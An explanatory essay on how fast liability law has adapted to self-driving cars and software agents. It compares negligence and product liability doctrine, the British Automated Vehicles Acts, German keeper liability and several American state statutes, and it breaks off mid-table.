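# How fast liability law has adapted to autonomous vehicles and software agents

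## What liability law does and how its delays can be measured

Liability law is the rules on who must pay when a person, a company or a product harms somebody. Most of these rules are older than computers and developed around drivers, employers, factories and shops, where a person had usually made the decision that led to the harm. Two kinds of technology now make such decisions on their own. Automated vehicles steer, brake and choose when to pull out into traffic. Software agents are programs that act for someone without approval of each step, for example by making offers, placing orders or turning down applications. The newest of them, AI agents, run on large AI models and plan their own steps towards a goal.

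Lawyers and judges often assume that liability law keeps up smoothly with new machines through court decisions, statutes and insurance. This assumption is partly about time, so it can be tested by comparing the dates when a machine reached the public, a law came into force, a victim received money and a higher court ruled.

### Who might pay an injured pedestrian

Suppose a car hits a woman on a crossing in an American city and breaks her leg. She has hospital bills and loses three months' wages. Several parties might have to pay her: the driver, the car's owner, an insurer, the carmaker, or the company that supplied the software.

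The simplest claim for a person injured in a crash is negligence against the driver. She has to show that the driver owed her a duty, broke it by acting unreasonably, and so caused a kind of harm that courts recognise. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), Bryant Walker Smith looked at about 80,000 American verdicts over motor vehicle injuries from 2006 to 2015 and found a negligence claim in 99% of them.

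The car's owner may be someone other than the driver. An owner who lends a car to a friend who is plainly drunk is negligent too. Some American states have also made blameless owners liable for crashes caused by careless borrowers, much as an employer is liable when an employee causes a crash at work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. For the owner it is a form of strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Perhaps a dozen states applied some version of it to car rental companies until Congress overrode them in 2005. The industry had estimated the cost at more than $100 million a year, and Smith infers from that figure that injured people could probably not have collected the money from the drivers.

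Because drivers often have little money, Britain, Germany and nearly every American state make motorists carry liability insurance. American minimums are low, however, and Smith notes that many sound claims never reach a court because the driver has minimal cover and no assets worth pursuing. Twelve states also limit lawsuits, according to Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). In these "no-fault" states the pedestrian collects first from an insurer, whoever caused the crash, and can sue the driver only if her losses pass a threshold. Whichever insurer pays may then try to recover the money from another responsible party, a step known as subrogation, so a victim can be paid before the companies settle their dispute.

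A carmaker can be held responsible under product liability law, which makes makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in production, such as a cracked brake line, and the maker is liable however careful the factory was. A design defect is present in every copy of the product, and the victim generally has to show that the design was unreasonable, often by pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have prevented her injury. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions. Product liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, though people often describe all of it as strict. Design and warning claims depend on what was reasonable, much as negligence claims do.

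Product liability cases are also expensive, since the victim usually needs expert witnesses. In Smith's data, juries sided with the defendant in 35% of motor vehicle negligence verdicts and 53% of motor vehicle product verdicts. When victims won, the median award was $30,000 for negligence and $2 million for product liability. Smith suspects that the cost of a complex product case keeps people with lesser injuries from pursuing one. A lawyer would probably tell the woman with the broken leg to sue the driver rather than the carmaker, which she can't do if the car has no driver.

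The software supplier is in a similar position to the carmaker, but there is a further doubt about whether software is a "product" under product liability law. Smith listed this as a threshold question.

Most disputes of this kind settle before they reach a judge or jury, which means that the victim gives up the claim in return for an agreed sum, often in private. Of roughly 4,000 motor vehicle injury cases that ended in American federal trial courts in 2015, only 3% got as far as a trial. Lawyers use the few verdicts as benchmarks when they bargain, but a verdict binds only the parties to it. Other courts must follow a rule only if a higher court above them sets it when deciding an appeal, which lawyers call binding precedent. The supreme court of Arizona, for example, cannot bind a judge in Texas. A binding precedent therefore requires that the losing party appeal and that the two sides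 not settle before the ruling. A company that expects to meet the same question in hundreds of later cases has a good reason to settle a case it might lose on appeal.

Negligence law usually doesn't compensate pure economic loss, which is a loss of money without injury or property damage, and this limit matters more for software agents than for cars. A pedestrian can claim lost wages that follow from a broken leg, but if the police also close the street, a café there usually can't claim for its lost trade. In England, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Can AI be sued*, a claim for economic harm generally needs a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily taken on responsibility to the other. Buyers can sometimes do better than bystanders. Toyota, for example, agreed in 2013 to pay more than $1 billion to settle a claim that worries about sudden acceleration had lowered the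 value of its cars. Someone who loses money because a program books the wrong flight or sells shares at the wrong price faces the same obstacle as the café, unless a contract or a special rule helps.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Whether the pedestrian has a driver to sue depends on how much of the driving the car was doing. The car industry describes this with a six-level scale, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, divides the scale between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 0 to 2 the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both, for example by keeping the car centred in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the human constantly watches the road. Most people call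 these features driver assistance, although SAE uses that phrase for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation".

From Level 3 up, an automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least in set conditions. A Level 3 system, such as one for traffic jams, can ask the human to take over, and the human must then do so. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi limited to one city, never needs a human to take over but works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 system would work everywhere.

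A driving automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) adds that a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. SAE's earlier summary, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "technical rather than legal". Courts do not have to treat them as settling who pays.

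The levels of automation show where the old rules become harder to apply. If the car that hit the woman was at Level 2, she has the ordinary claim against the driver. At Level 3 the driver may have been entitled to look away, and Abraham and Rabin consider a car that should have alerted the driver to take over but did not. If the alert was designed to sound and failed, she has a claim for a manufacturing defect and needs only to prove the failure. If the software never recognised that a human was needed, she has to argue about how good it should have been, which is a dispute over design or warnings. At Level 4 nobody was driving, so she can no longer bring the cheaper claim against a careless driver.

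### The assumption and the early forecasts

There is a good case that liability law will cope with autonomous vehicles and software agents. Negligence requires reasonable care and mentions no technology, so judges can extend it to new machines by analogy, as historians of tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) have traced for earlier inventions. Where analogy gives a bad result, a legislature can change the law, and by then it will know more than it did when the machine was new. Insurers pay most victims without waiting for courts or legislatures, and they account for the remaining legal uncertainty in their premiums. On this view, a long wait for a statute or a leading case is harmless because few people need one.

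In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the fullest recent version of this argument, a 130-page legal statement on harm from AI. The law firm Wiggin, in *Liability for AI Harms*, quotes its central claim, that negligence has shown an ability "to adapt, incrementally, to novel factual situations". The barristers who drafted it saw no conceptual reason why courts could not apply negligence to failures of AI, but accepted, as the *Law Gazette* reported, that no court appeared to have done so yet. They also discussed gaps in the law. Negligence gives a victim no remedy if everyone who deployed the system acted reasonably, and Britain's strict product liability, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not cover software on its own. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* (Whittaker, 2026), a summary by a member of the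 Taskforce's expert group, suggests that the software gap may need legislation. The statement is strong evidence that English lawyers can reason their way to answers, but weaker evidence about when a victim will be able to rely on one.

Scholars of automated vehicles had argued over the same assumption some years earlier. Smith concluded in 2017 that existing product liability, though imperfect, was "probably compatible" with automated driving. He reasoned that as software replaces human drivers, more of the remaining crashes will lead to claims against companies, but there should be fewer crashes, so the industry will bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". He estimated that if every car in the United States drove itself, this halved the cost of crashes, and companies paid 54% of the remaining cost, they could cover it with about 8 cents per mile travelled, or about $15,000 per new car if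 they recovered it all at the point of sale. Smith called such sums large but not extraordinary, and admitted that the 54% was essentially arbitrary.

He did not expect the companies to have an easy time in court. A victim could argue that the system performed unreasonably if either a human driver or another automated system would have done better in the same situation. Evidence that the car was safer on average would generally be irrelevant. He also distinguished exposure from uncertainty, which people conflate when they talk about a "liability problem". Exposure is the amount a company will have to pay, which it can build into the price if it can predict it. Uncertainty about that amount, which is the main way slow law harms companies, can delay a product or raise its price even if the company eventually pays a modest sum.

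Abraham and Rabin were more pessimistic about the doctrine, but their concern was with a more distant future than their critics sometimes noticed. They wrote when nobody could buy even a Level 3 car, and they expected a transition of perhaps thirty years in which negligence and product liability should stay as they were. Their proposal would take effect only when about a quarter of all registered vehicles were at Level 4 or 5, a figure they offered as a placeholder. Manufacturers would then finance a fund to pay for every bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such vehicles, with no need to prove a defect. This single national rule would replace most lawsuits. They modeled it on workers' compensation, which took most workplace injuries out of the courts a century ago.

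Abraham and Rabin thought the concept of a defect would stop being useful. With no driver to warn, warning defects would largely disappear. Design cases would become contests between experts over software, some of it a trade secret, and if the software kept changing as it learned from data, it would be hard to identify the reasonable alternative design. They argued that existing tort doctrine would be "anachronistic and obsolete" once automated vehicles dominate. Smith had seen the same difficulty of proof, but he thought automation could also make proof easier, because automated cars record a great deal and a jury might in some cases watch a re-creation of the crash. Abraham and Rabin conceded in a footnote that such data might make causes easier to find. The main question between them is whether design cases over software will be merely expensive or unworkable, and it would take a run of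 real cases to settle that.

In a 2018 review of their article for the website Jotwell, Ellen Bublick doubted that the proposal was as new as its title suggested. The idea that an enterprise should pay for the accidents it produces, because it can spread the cost and is best placed to prevent them, was already decades old. She suggested that automated vehicles might not need a special law.

*Commuting to Mars* (Ryan Calo, 2019) raised a different objection. Calo had little quarrel with the scheme for cars as Americans then used them, but he thought the technology was too uncertain for sweeping national legislation. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation had expected the intelligence to be built into the road, with cars following virtual rails, and it demonstrated this successfully in California in 1997. A liability scheme designed for that future would have been of little use. Calo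 expected fleets owned and run by technology companies or cities to replace private cars, and he wanted to leave states and courts room to experiment. His title refers to old science fiction in which businessmen commute to Mars, served by stewardesses in short skirts, because the writers imagined new technology in an unchanged society.

Abraham and Rabin answered him in *The Future is Almost Here* (2019). They argued that waiting is also a choice, because product liability applies by default to any automated vehicle that hits someone. The 25% threshold was meant to give society time to see what kind of transport had developed. This seems right as far as it goes, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal. All of these scholars expected the existing rules to govern the first generation of automated vehicles, but they differed over how well that would go and what should follow. None of them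 forecast how many years a court would need to say what the existing rules required.

### Four delays and a test of clarity

The delay is measured from the deployment date, the day the public could first use a technology or be harmed by it. Trials on public roads count because a test car can hit someone. In February 2016, for example, one of Google's research cars had a minor crash with a public bus.

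Four delays follow, and each measures something different.

| Delay | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Statute delay | Deployment date | A law in force that fixes who is liable |
| Application delay | Passing of a law | Its first application to real products |
| Claim delay | Injury | Final judgment or settlement |
| Precedent delay | Deployment date | First appeal ruling on the point that binds other courts |

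An invented example shows how much these delays can differ. A company starts a driverless shuttle service on 1 March 2012. On 1 June 2013 a shuttle injures a cyclist, and the company settles with him on 1 December 2015, a claim delay of two and a half years. Parliament passes an act on 1 March 2016 that makes operators strictly liable, and it comes into force a year later, so the statute delay is five years. But the act covers only models on an official list, and the minister adds the first shuttle on 1 March 2019. The application delay, counted from the act's passage, is three years. Another victim, hurt before the act, refuses to settle, and the country's highest court rules on her case on 1 March 2020, which makes the precedent delay eight years.

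A person hit by the shuttle in 2018 would have had to rely on the old rules, because the statute then in force did not cover it. The statute delay alone does not show this. The cyclist received his money fairly soon, but other victims learned nothing from his settlement, particularly if its terms were secret. A legislature can also act before the machines arrive. If the act had come into force in March 2010, the statute delay would have been minus two years, and the application delay would have become the more important measure. If an event has not happened yet, the delay is still running and can only be given as a minimum.

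Measuring the delay also requires an end point. Liability law has adapted to a technology in a particular country or state once a competent lawyer there could tell a victim whom to sue, under what rule, and with what proof. The rule can be old or new, can come from a court or a legislature, and need not be generous to the victim. For example, a café owner who asks about compensation for a lost day's trade usually gets a clear answer, even though it is disappointing.

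The lack of a special statute is not in itself a delay. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar point about the internet in 1996, in a passage that Bublick cites. He argued that the best way to learn the law of a specialised field is to study general rules, and that nobody needs a separate "law of the horse". When carmakers began to sell driver assistance, a pedestrian's claim against an inattentive driver was already clear. For a claim against the carmaker, a lawyer would have known that product liability applied, but could not have said with any confidence what the pedestrian would have to prove about the software, or how much the driver's inattention would reduce what the carmaker owed.

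The law's clarity therefore has to be judged separately for each question, and questions of proof tend to be settled last. An English lawyer can now use the Taskforce's 2026 statement, for example, to tell a client whom to sue for many harms from AI and on what rule. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, thought the gap on proving that an autonomous system caused the loss was more theoretical than real, but told the *Law Gazette* that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases".

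## Britain and Germany: rules on who pays before the cars arrived

A statute delay is negative when the law is in force before the machine reaches the public. Britain and Germany are the main examples for automated driving. Britain passed a special Act in 2018, when no member of the public there could ride in a car that drove itself unsupervised. Germany has held the keeper of any car strictly liable since 1909, and it adapted that rule to automation in 2017 and 2021. Liability law should be more likely to keep pace with machines in these two countries than elsewhere.

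### The British Act of 2018

British motor insurance pays when somebody is liable for a crash, and a driver is normally liable only if careless. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), compulsory insurance has historically aimed to get compensation to crash victims quickly and fairly. But if a car was driving itself and nobody at the wheel was careless, the driver's policy has no liability to cover, and an injured person can only pursue the carmaker.

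Parliament made the insurer itself liable. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the transport secretary to keep a list of vehicles that, in the minister's opinion, can safely drive themselves in at least some situations and may lawfully do so on British roads. Only a listed vehicle counts as an "automated vehicle". The law treats it as driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, which excludes Level 2 features, however they are marketed.

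If a listed car hits the woman while driving itself, Section 2 makes the car's insurer liable for her injury. She has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can't use the wording of the policy to escape this strict liability. If a public body lawfully runs the car without insurance, the owner pays instead. The rule covers death, injury and damage to property, but it doesn't cover damage to the car itself or to goods it was carrying for payment, and the café owner still gets nothing for lost trade.

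Compulsory motor insurance usually has to cover only third parties, not an injured driver, but Section 2 also protects a "driver" who legitimately handed control to the car, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*.

Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was partly at fault, by the same share as in an ordinary accident. To make that calculation possible, section 6 requires the court to treat the car's behaviour as the insurer's own fault. The comparison is awkward because the judge has to weigh a pedestrian's careless step against the movements of a machine that nobody has had to prove careless. The judge might measure the machine against a good human driver or against a good automated system, and the choice could change the award. No cars have been listed, so no cases have settled the question. Under section 3, the person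 in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself at the wrong time, although the insurer must still pay everyone else.

Section 4 deals with owners who alter their car's software or fail to update it. Suppose a man installs an alteration that his policy prohibits, or ignores an update that he ought to know is critical to safety, and the car then injures him and a cyclist. The policy may exclude his own claim, but the insurer must still pay the cyclist, and can then recover the money from him to the extent the policy provides.

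The carmaker becomes involved only under section 5. Once a judgment, an arbitration or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer's claim is therefore no stronger than the victim's would have been. It has to prove that the maker was negligent or the product defective, and it faces the software gap that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce described. The dispute over design that worried Abraham and Rabin remains, but an insurer with lawyers and time now has to fight it, and the woman can spend her compensation in the meantime. This is a large improvement for her, but it does not change what a maker owes when its software drives badly.

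In such a dispute, an insurer would also need data to establish whether the human or the system was in control. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* points out that the Act has no rules on capturing or accessing vehicle data. Industry commentators and members of the House of Lords raised this while the bill was going through Parliament. The government seems to have left such rules out to avoid taking a position that international rules might later contradict.

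The Act became law on 19 July 2018. The government was then aiming to have fully self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*. Part 1 came into force on 21 April 2021 in Great Britain but not Northern Ireland. The tort scholar James Goudkamp calls it by far the most significant British development on civil liability for automated vehicles. The government's web page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) opened on 20 April 2022 with no entries and still had none in May 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Liability to Licensing* (2026), attributed the empty list largely to the lack of such vehicles and to the government's focus on electric car charging, which the other half of the Act covers. The transport secretary must report to Parliament on how well the liability rules work within two years of first publishing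 a list, so the two-year period has not started.

### The British Act of 2024

The 2018 rules determine who pays the victim of a crash caused by a listed car. They do not determine who is responsible for the driving itself, for example who faces prosecution when a car drives itself through a red light, or who has to keep the software safe after the sale. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that advise on law reform, to review these questions. The commissions consulted the public three times and reported in January 2022, almost four years later. They judged the insurer-first rule adequate for the time being and concentrated on the other questions.

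The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* put most of their scheme into law. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously" safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to intervene. A separate statement of principles sets the safety standard, and must aim for a level at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

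Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is typically the manufacturer or the software developer. The company takes general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test after it goes on sale, and it must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

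The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is engaged, and cannot commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives. If the car jumps a red light while the user is reading in a traffic jam, for example, the user has committed no offence. If the car demands that the user take over, the immunity lasts until the end of a set transition period, after which the user is responsible for the driving like any other driver. The immunity also doesn't cover leaving the car parked illegally, failing to pay a toll, or using the system outside its authorised conditions after deliberate interference with the car. Nor does it cover the user's own condition, so the user must still be sober.

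Some journeys, such as driverless taxi rides, have no such person. The 2024 Act requires these to have a licensed operator, who has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act makes it a crime to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

Most of this is criminal law and regulation, and immunity from prosecution does not compensate victims. They will still claim under the 2018 rules, which the new Act only partly amends. It replaces the list with vehicles authorised under the new scheme, and the insurer remains liable as before. It also partly fills the gap over data by letting the minister require companies to collect information and share it with private businesses, including insurers.

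Parliament left nearly everything else to later regulations, which ministers have introduced piecemeal. The dates below come mainly from the two Acts and from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2018 | The first Act becomes law |
| 21 April 2021 | Its liability rules come into force |
| January 2022 | The Law Commissions report |
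| 20 May 2024 | The second Act becomes law |
| 15 May 2026 | Rules on permits for automated passenger services come into force |
| 22 May 2026 | Applications open for driverless pilots |
| 9 September 2026 | Consultation on the safety principles closes |
| 7 January 2027 | Only listed or authorised vehicles may be marketed with words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" |
| Late 2027 | Planned start of the full regime |

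The last date could move, because the Act lets the transport secretary set it. The minister also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, which were still in draft in September 2026. The pilots are therefore temporary, and they rely on the old list, which the 2024 Act will abolish. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) traces them to a government decision in June 2025 to bring commercial self-driving forward by a year.

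### Who would pay in London in late 2026

When the government opened applications in May 2026, it said passengers might be able to book rides later that year (*Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). Since 3 September 2026, paying passengers in London have ridden in automated cars booked through the Uber app and running on software from the British start-up Wayve. But each car has a licensed driver in the front seat. Uber and Wayve used the ordinary licensing system for private hire cars, under which the driver must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible throughout the journey (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). The service started with 12 cars. Transport for London (TfL) had cleared up to 15 by the end of September, and all rides were still supervised on 1 November (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks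 More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026).

If one of these cars hits the woman on the crossing, the insurer-first rule of the 2018 Act does not apply. The car is not on the list, and a human is monitoring it, so in the Act's terms it is not driving itself. She has an ordinary negligence claim against the driver, which his insurance will cover. That is enough in most crashes, but if the software swerves without warning and the driver has half a second to react, a court may well find that he wasn't careless. She would then have to argue that Wayve or Uber was negligent in putting the system on the road, or attempt a product claim, because the Act excludes the car even when the driver could not have prevented the crash.

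Driverless pilots come under different rules. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver. A successful applicant receives exemptions from rules that a driverless car cannot obey, such as a 1986 regulation against leaving motor vehicles unattended. The minister adds the vehicle to the 2018 list, and the operator must show insurance that covers the insurer's liability under section 2. A passenger service also needs a permit, which requires the local licensing authority's consent. The victim of an accident in a lawful driverless pilot would therefore have the full benefit of the 2018 Act.

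That protection depends on the car being listed, and pilots are linked to the list only by guidance, which Jones Day describes as non-statutory and open to change. The 2024 Act allows permits for vehicles that a company is using in a trial, and doesn't require these to be listed or authorised. A trial car with a safety driver could therefore carry passengers under a permit while remaining outside the insurer-first rule. In late 2026, someone injured by an unlisted car would still have to sue whoever was careless, as in 2017.

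No driverless pilot had tested these rules by the autumn. Popa reported on 4 September that nobody had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that several American and Chinese cities had fully autonomous passenger services but Europe still had none.

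### Germany's keeper

Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, whose core dates from a 1909 statute, the keeper of a motor vehicle must compensate anyone whom its operation kills or injures, and anyone whose property it damages, even if no driver was careless. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle on their own account and controls its use, usually the owner, and is liable whether or not they were driving. The only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary external event such as a natural disaster. German courts do not accept a technical failure of the vehicle as force majeure, so the keeper is liable if the brakes fail, and the same reasoning applies if the software fails.

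Every keeper must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly against the insurer, which may then pursue the manufacturer. The woman with the broken leg would therefore have been in much the same position in Germany in 1990 as a British victim of a listed car is now. Her damages would fall if she had been careless, and she would have to prove fault to recover more than the statutory ceiling.

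The 2017 amendments, in force from 21 June that year, did not change section 7. Their main purpose was to let people use what the statute calls highly and fully automated driving functions, which correspond roughly to Level 3. Before then, drivers who took their eyes off the road breached their duty of care, whatever the car could do. The new section 1b allowed them to turn away from the traffic while the system drove, as long as they stayed alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompted them to, or when they ought to have noticed an obvious problem. This matters for drivers' own liability because German law presumes that a driver in a crash was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The standard is vague, however, and only court decisions can settle how alert a driver reading email has to be.

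Germany also doubled the ceilings on strict liability for crashes that the automated function caused, from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries and from €1 million to €2 million for property. Section 63a required the car to record when control passed between human and system, which is the "black box" that Herbert Smith Freehills found missing from British law. The keeper must normally delete the records after six months, but after three years if the car was in an accident.

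Germany's 2021 amendments, in force from 28 July of that year, allowed driverless vehicles on the road within approved operating areas. The law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, and who can work from a remote control room. The keeper must also insure the supervisor. In a driverless taxi fleet, the operating company will normally be the keeper, so it is strictly liable without any new rule. Keeper liability had never applied to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour. That exception made sense for tractors but would have excused the keeper of a slow driverless shuttle, so the legislature removed it for vehicles driving autonomously.

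If an automated car crashes in Germany while its driver is lawfully reading, everyone else it injures can claim from the keeper's insurer, but the driver must rely on product liability or his own insurance. This is because keeper liability excludes people who were operating the vehicle, and the 2017 amendments define the person who switches on the automated function as its driver. British law closed this gap in 2018. The insurer's claim against the manufacturer is also no easier in Germany than in Britain. However, Germany does have a route to stricter liability for software through the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which its courts must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

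### How early the law was

On 17 May 2022, Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany, a Level 3 system that worked in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The amendments that permitted it had been in force for almost five years, so the statute delay was about minus five years. Measured from the keeper's basic liability, which dates from 1909, the delay was minus 113 years. The second figure better describes the position of an injured pedestrian, who could have relied on the 1909 rule even if the legislature had not acted in 2017.

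Britain's statute delay has no final value yet because no driverless car has reached the public. The liability rules came into force in April 2021, so by December 2026 they were more than five and a half years early, and that lead is still growing. Britain looks worse on the application delay, which is counted from July 2018, when Parliament passed the first Act. More than eight years later, no insurer has paid anyone under it.

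Mercedes drove a prototype about 100 kilometres on ordinary German roads in August 2013, and British trials with safety drivers were under way by 2017. Both countries' special statutes came about four years after these trials. This delay hardly matters for Germany, because the keeper of the prototype was strictly liable anyway. In Britain, the victim of a trial car would have had a claim against a careless safety driver, but an uncertain claim if the safety driver had been careful. The negative figure is therefore right for unsupervised cars, but it overstates how early the law came for the supervised cars that preceded them.

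### Whether legislating early had a cost

A defender of early legislation could say that an unused law does no harm, since keeping it until the first victim needs it takes little effort. The law might even bring the cars sooner, because companies and insurers would know what they would be liable for.

Britain's experience gives little support to the hope that settling liability early brings driverless cars sooner. Britain had a rule on who pays eight years before its first self-driving taxi ride, which still had a human at the wheel, and American and Chinese cities got driverless taxis first. The British rule did not authorise driverless services. Jones Day describes the 2026 pilot scheme as the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial operation in Great Britain, so for almost eight years the country had settled liability for a service that nobody could lawfully offer.

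The German record is more encouraging, at least for Level 3. The 2017 amendments let drivers look away from the road, and Mercedes probably could not have sold its Level 3 system without that change. But the amendments applied only to systems that met international technical rules or had a special EU approval. The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping did not come into force until January 2021, and the German vehicle authority approved the Mercedes system that December. Engineering and technical regulation accounted for most of the five-year wait.

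The same technical rule allows a rough comparison between the two countries. In April 2021 the British government announced that cars with automated lane keeping could qualify as self-driving. Both countries then had a clear rule on who would pay, but only Germany got such a car. One reason may be that British drivers still had no immunity from prosecution, which came only with the 2024 Act and is not yet in force. The size of the market and the company's own plans could explain the difference just as well, so this is weak evidence that carmakers are seldom waiting for a rule on compensation. The German law of 2021 points the same way, since it opened the roads to driverless vehicles and the country still had no driverless passenger service more than five years later.

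There is little sign that early liability law held the cars back, either. The London dispute is about permission and the technology. The government had promised robotaxis by the spring of 2026, and anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had caused the delay by not producing the guidelines companies needed. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, interviewed people at TfL and the companies and found a more complicated mix of infighting, technical limits and city politics. The permit rules also make it hard to blame TfL alone. Wong, in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*, notes that a local authority has six weeks to answer a request for consent, and that silence counts as consent. An operator might still hesitate to launch in a city whose transport authority had never expressly agreed. The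 London Assembly's committee wants TfL to look closely before agreeing, partly because it doubts that safety figures from American cities will hold on London's roads.

Other parts of vehicle law are probably a greater obstacle. The Department for Transport warns that a vehicle without a driver's seat or manual controls is unlikely to get approval, because nobody has yet adapted the approval rules to such designs.

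Both countries guessed wrong, mostly about timing. Britain's target year of 2021 passed without a single self-driving car. The German legislature required a scientific evaluation of the 2017 rules after the end of 2019, more than two years before anyone could buy a car to which they applied. Britain's list will probably gain its first entry from a temporary pilot scheme, shortly before the 2024 Act abolishes the list. These mistakes did fairly little harm because they concerned procedure and left the main liability rules intact. Section 2 of the British Act covers an insured car that drives itself, regardless of who owns it, how it works or when it arrives. Calo's warning about writing laws for a future that never comes applies more to detailed schemes than to a rule like this.

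The less visible drawback of an early statute is that it can make the law look more settled than it is. In February 2026 Simmons & Simmons wrote that the 2018 Act "already governs compensation for accidents involving automated driving". The firm mentioned in the same article that the government had published no list of the vehicles to which the Act applies, so the Act did not yet cover any car in Britain.

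## American states and Congress: permission to drive came before rules on who pays

American states mostly allowed self-driving cars on the road before deciding who would pay for crashes, whereas Britain settled liability first. In June 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a statute on autonomous vehicles, after lobbying by Google, which was already testing self-driving cars in California. The statute required Nevada's motor vehicle department to write rules on licences, insurance and safety, but did not determine who would pay if a self-driving car hit somebody. In May 2012 the department licensed a Google Toyota Prius for testing.

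In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle design, while the states register vehicles, license drivers and make most of the law on compensation. A state that wanted driverless cars had to change traffic rules that assumed a human driver. It could also decide who could be sued in the driver's place, but very few did. Quidachay-Swan (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Current State Liability Legislation*, counted 29 states with laws on automated vehicles in November 2018. Only Michigan, Nevada, Tennessee and the District of Columbia had addressed liability, and only Michigan and Tennessee had dealt with who is responsible for a crash. The Nevada and District provisions mainly protect a carmaker when somebody else converts its car to drive itself.

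Some places are still debating whether to allow autonomous vehicles. A bill to allow deployment in the District stalled in committee in November 2026 over jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Illinois lawmakers were still considering whether to allow tests (Malevska, 2026, *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated into public*).

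### Michigan, Tennessee and Texas

Michigan's acts of December 2016 let a carmaker that meets certain criteria run a "SAVE project", in practice a robotaxi service within a defined area. The carmaker is liable for each incident in which the automated driving system is "at fault".

If a car in such a fleet breaks the leg of the woman on the crossing, she knows to sue the manufacturer, though an insurer would pay her medical bills first because Michigan is a no-fault state. To recover more from the manufacturer, she must show that the system was at fault, which could plausibly mean two things. If it means driving that would be careless in a human, she needs a witness who saw the car run a red light, for example. If it means a defect in the software, as Quidachay-Swan reads it, she needs engineers to prove the defect. The rule also covers only cars in the fleet, so it doesn't apply to a Michigan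 driver who buys a car with an automated driving system, or to anyone that car hits.

Tennessee's law of 2017 covers private cars too, but it leaves the victim less certain who is liable. Under the Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2018), liability depends on product liability law, common law (law made by judges) and other existing law. When a court decides whether the owner is liable, it treats the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver if the system was fully engaged and "operated reasonably" according to the manufacturer's instructions.

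Suppose the owner was reading, as the manual allowed, when the car hit the woman. She can no longer argue that the owner drove carelessly, because the law treats the system as the driver. The system has no money and can't be sued, so she is left with the harder claim, against the manufacturer. Her lawyer would probably look first for something the owner did wrong, such as using the system in snow against the instructions, because the owner would then lose the statute's protection. The statute therefore makes the owner's position fairly clear but leaves the victim to rely on the rules that already existed.

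Texas used a third formula in the same year. It made the owner of the automated driving system the operator of the vehicle, but "solely" for the purpose of traffic laws. Police can therefore hold the owner responsible for running a red light, but the rule has no direct effect on injury claims. For a privately owned car, it also isn't obvious whether the system's owner is the buyer or the company that licenses the software.

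| Law | Who counts as the driver | What an injured pedestrian gains |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2016 | The system, for traffic law | A named defendant, the manufacturer, but only for SAVE fleets and only if the system was at fault |
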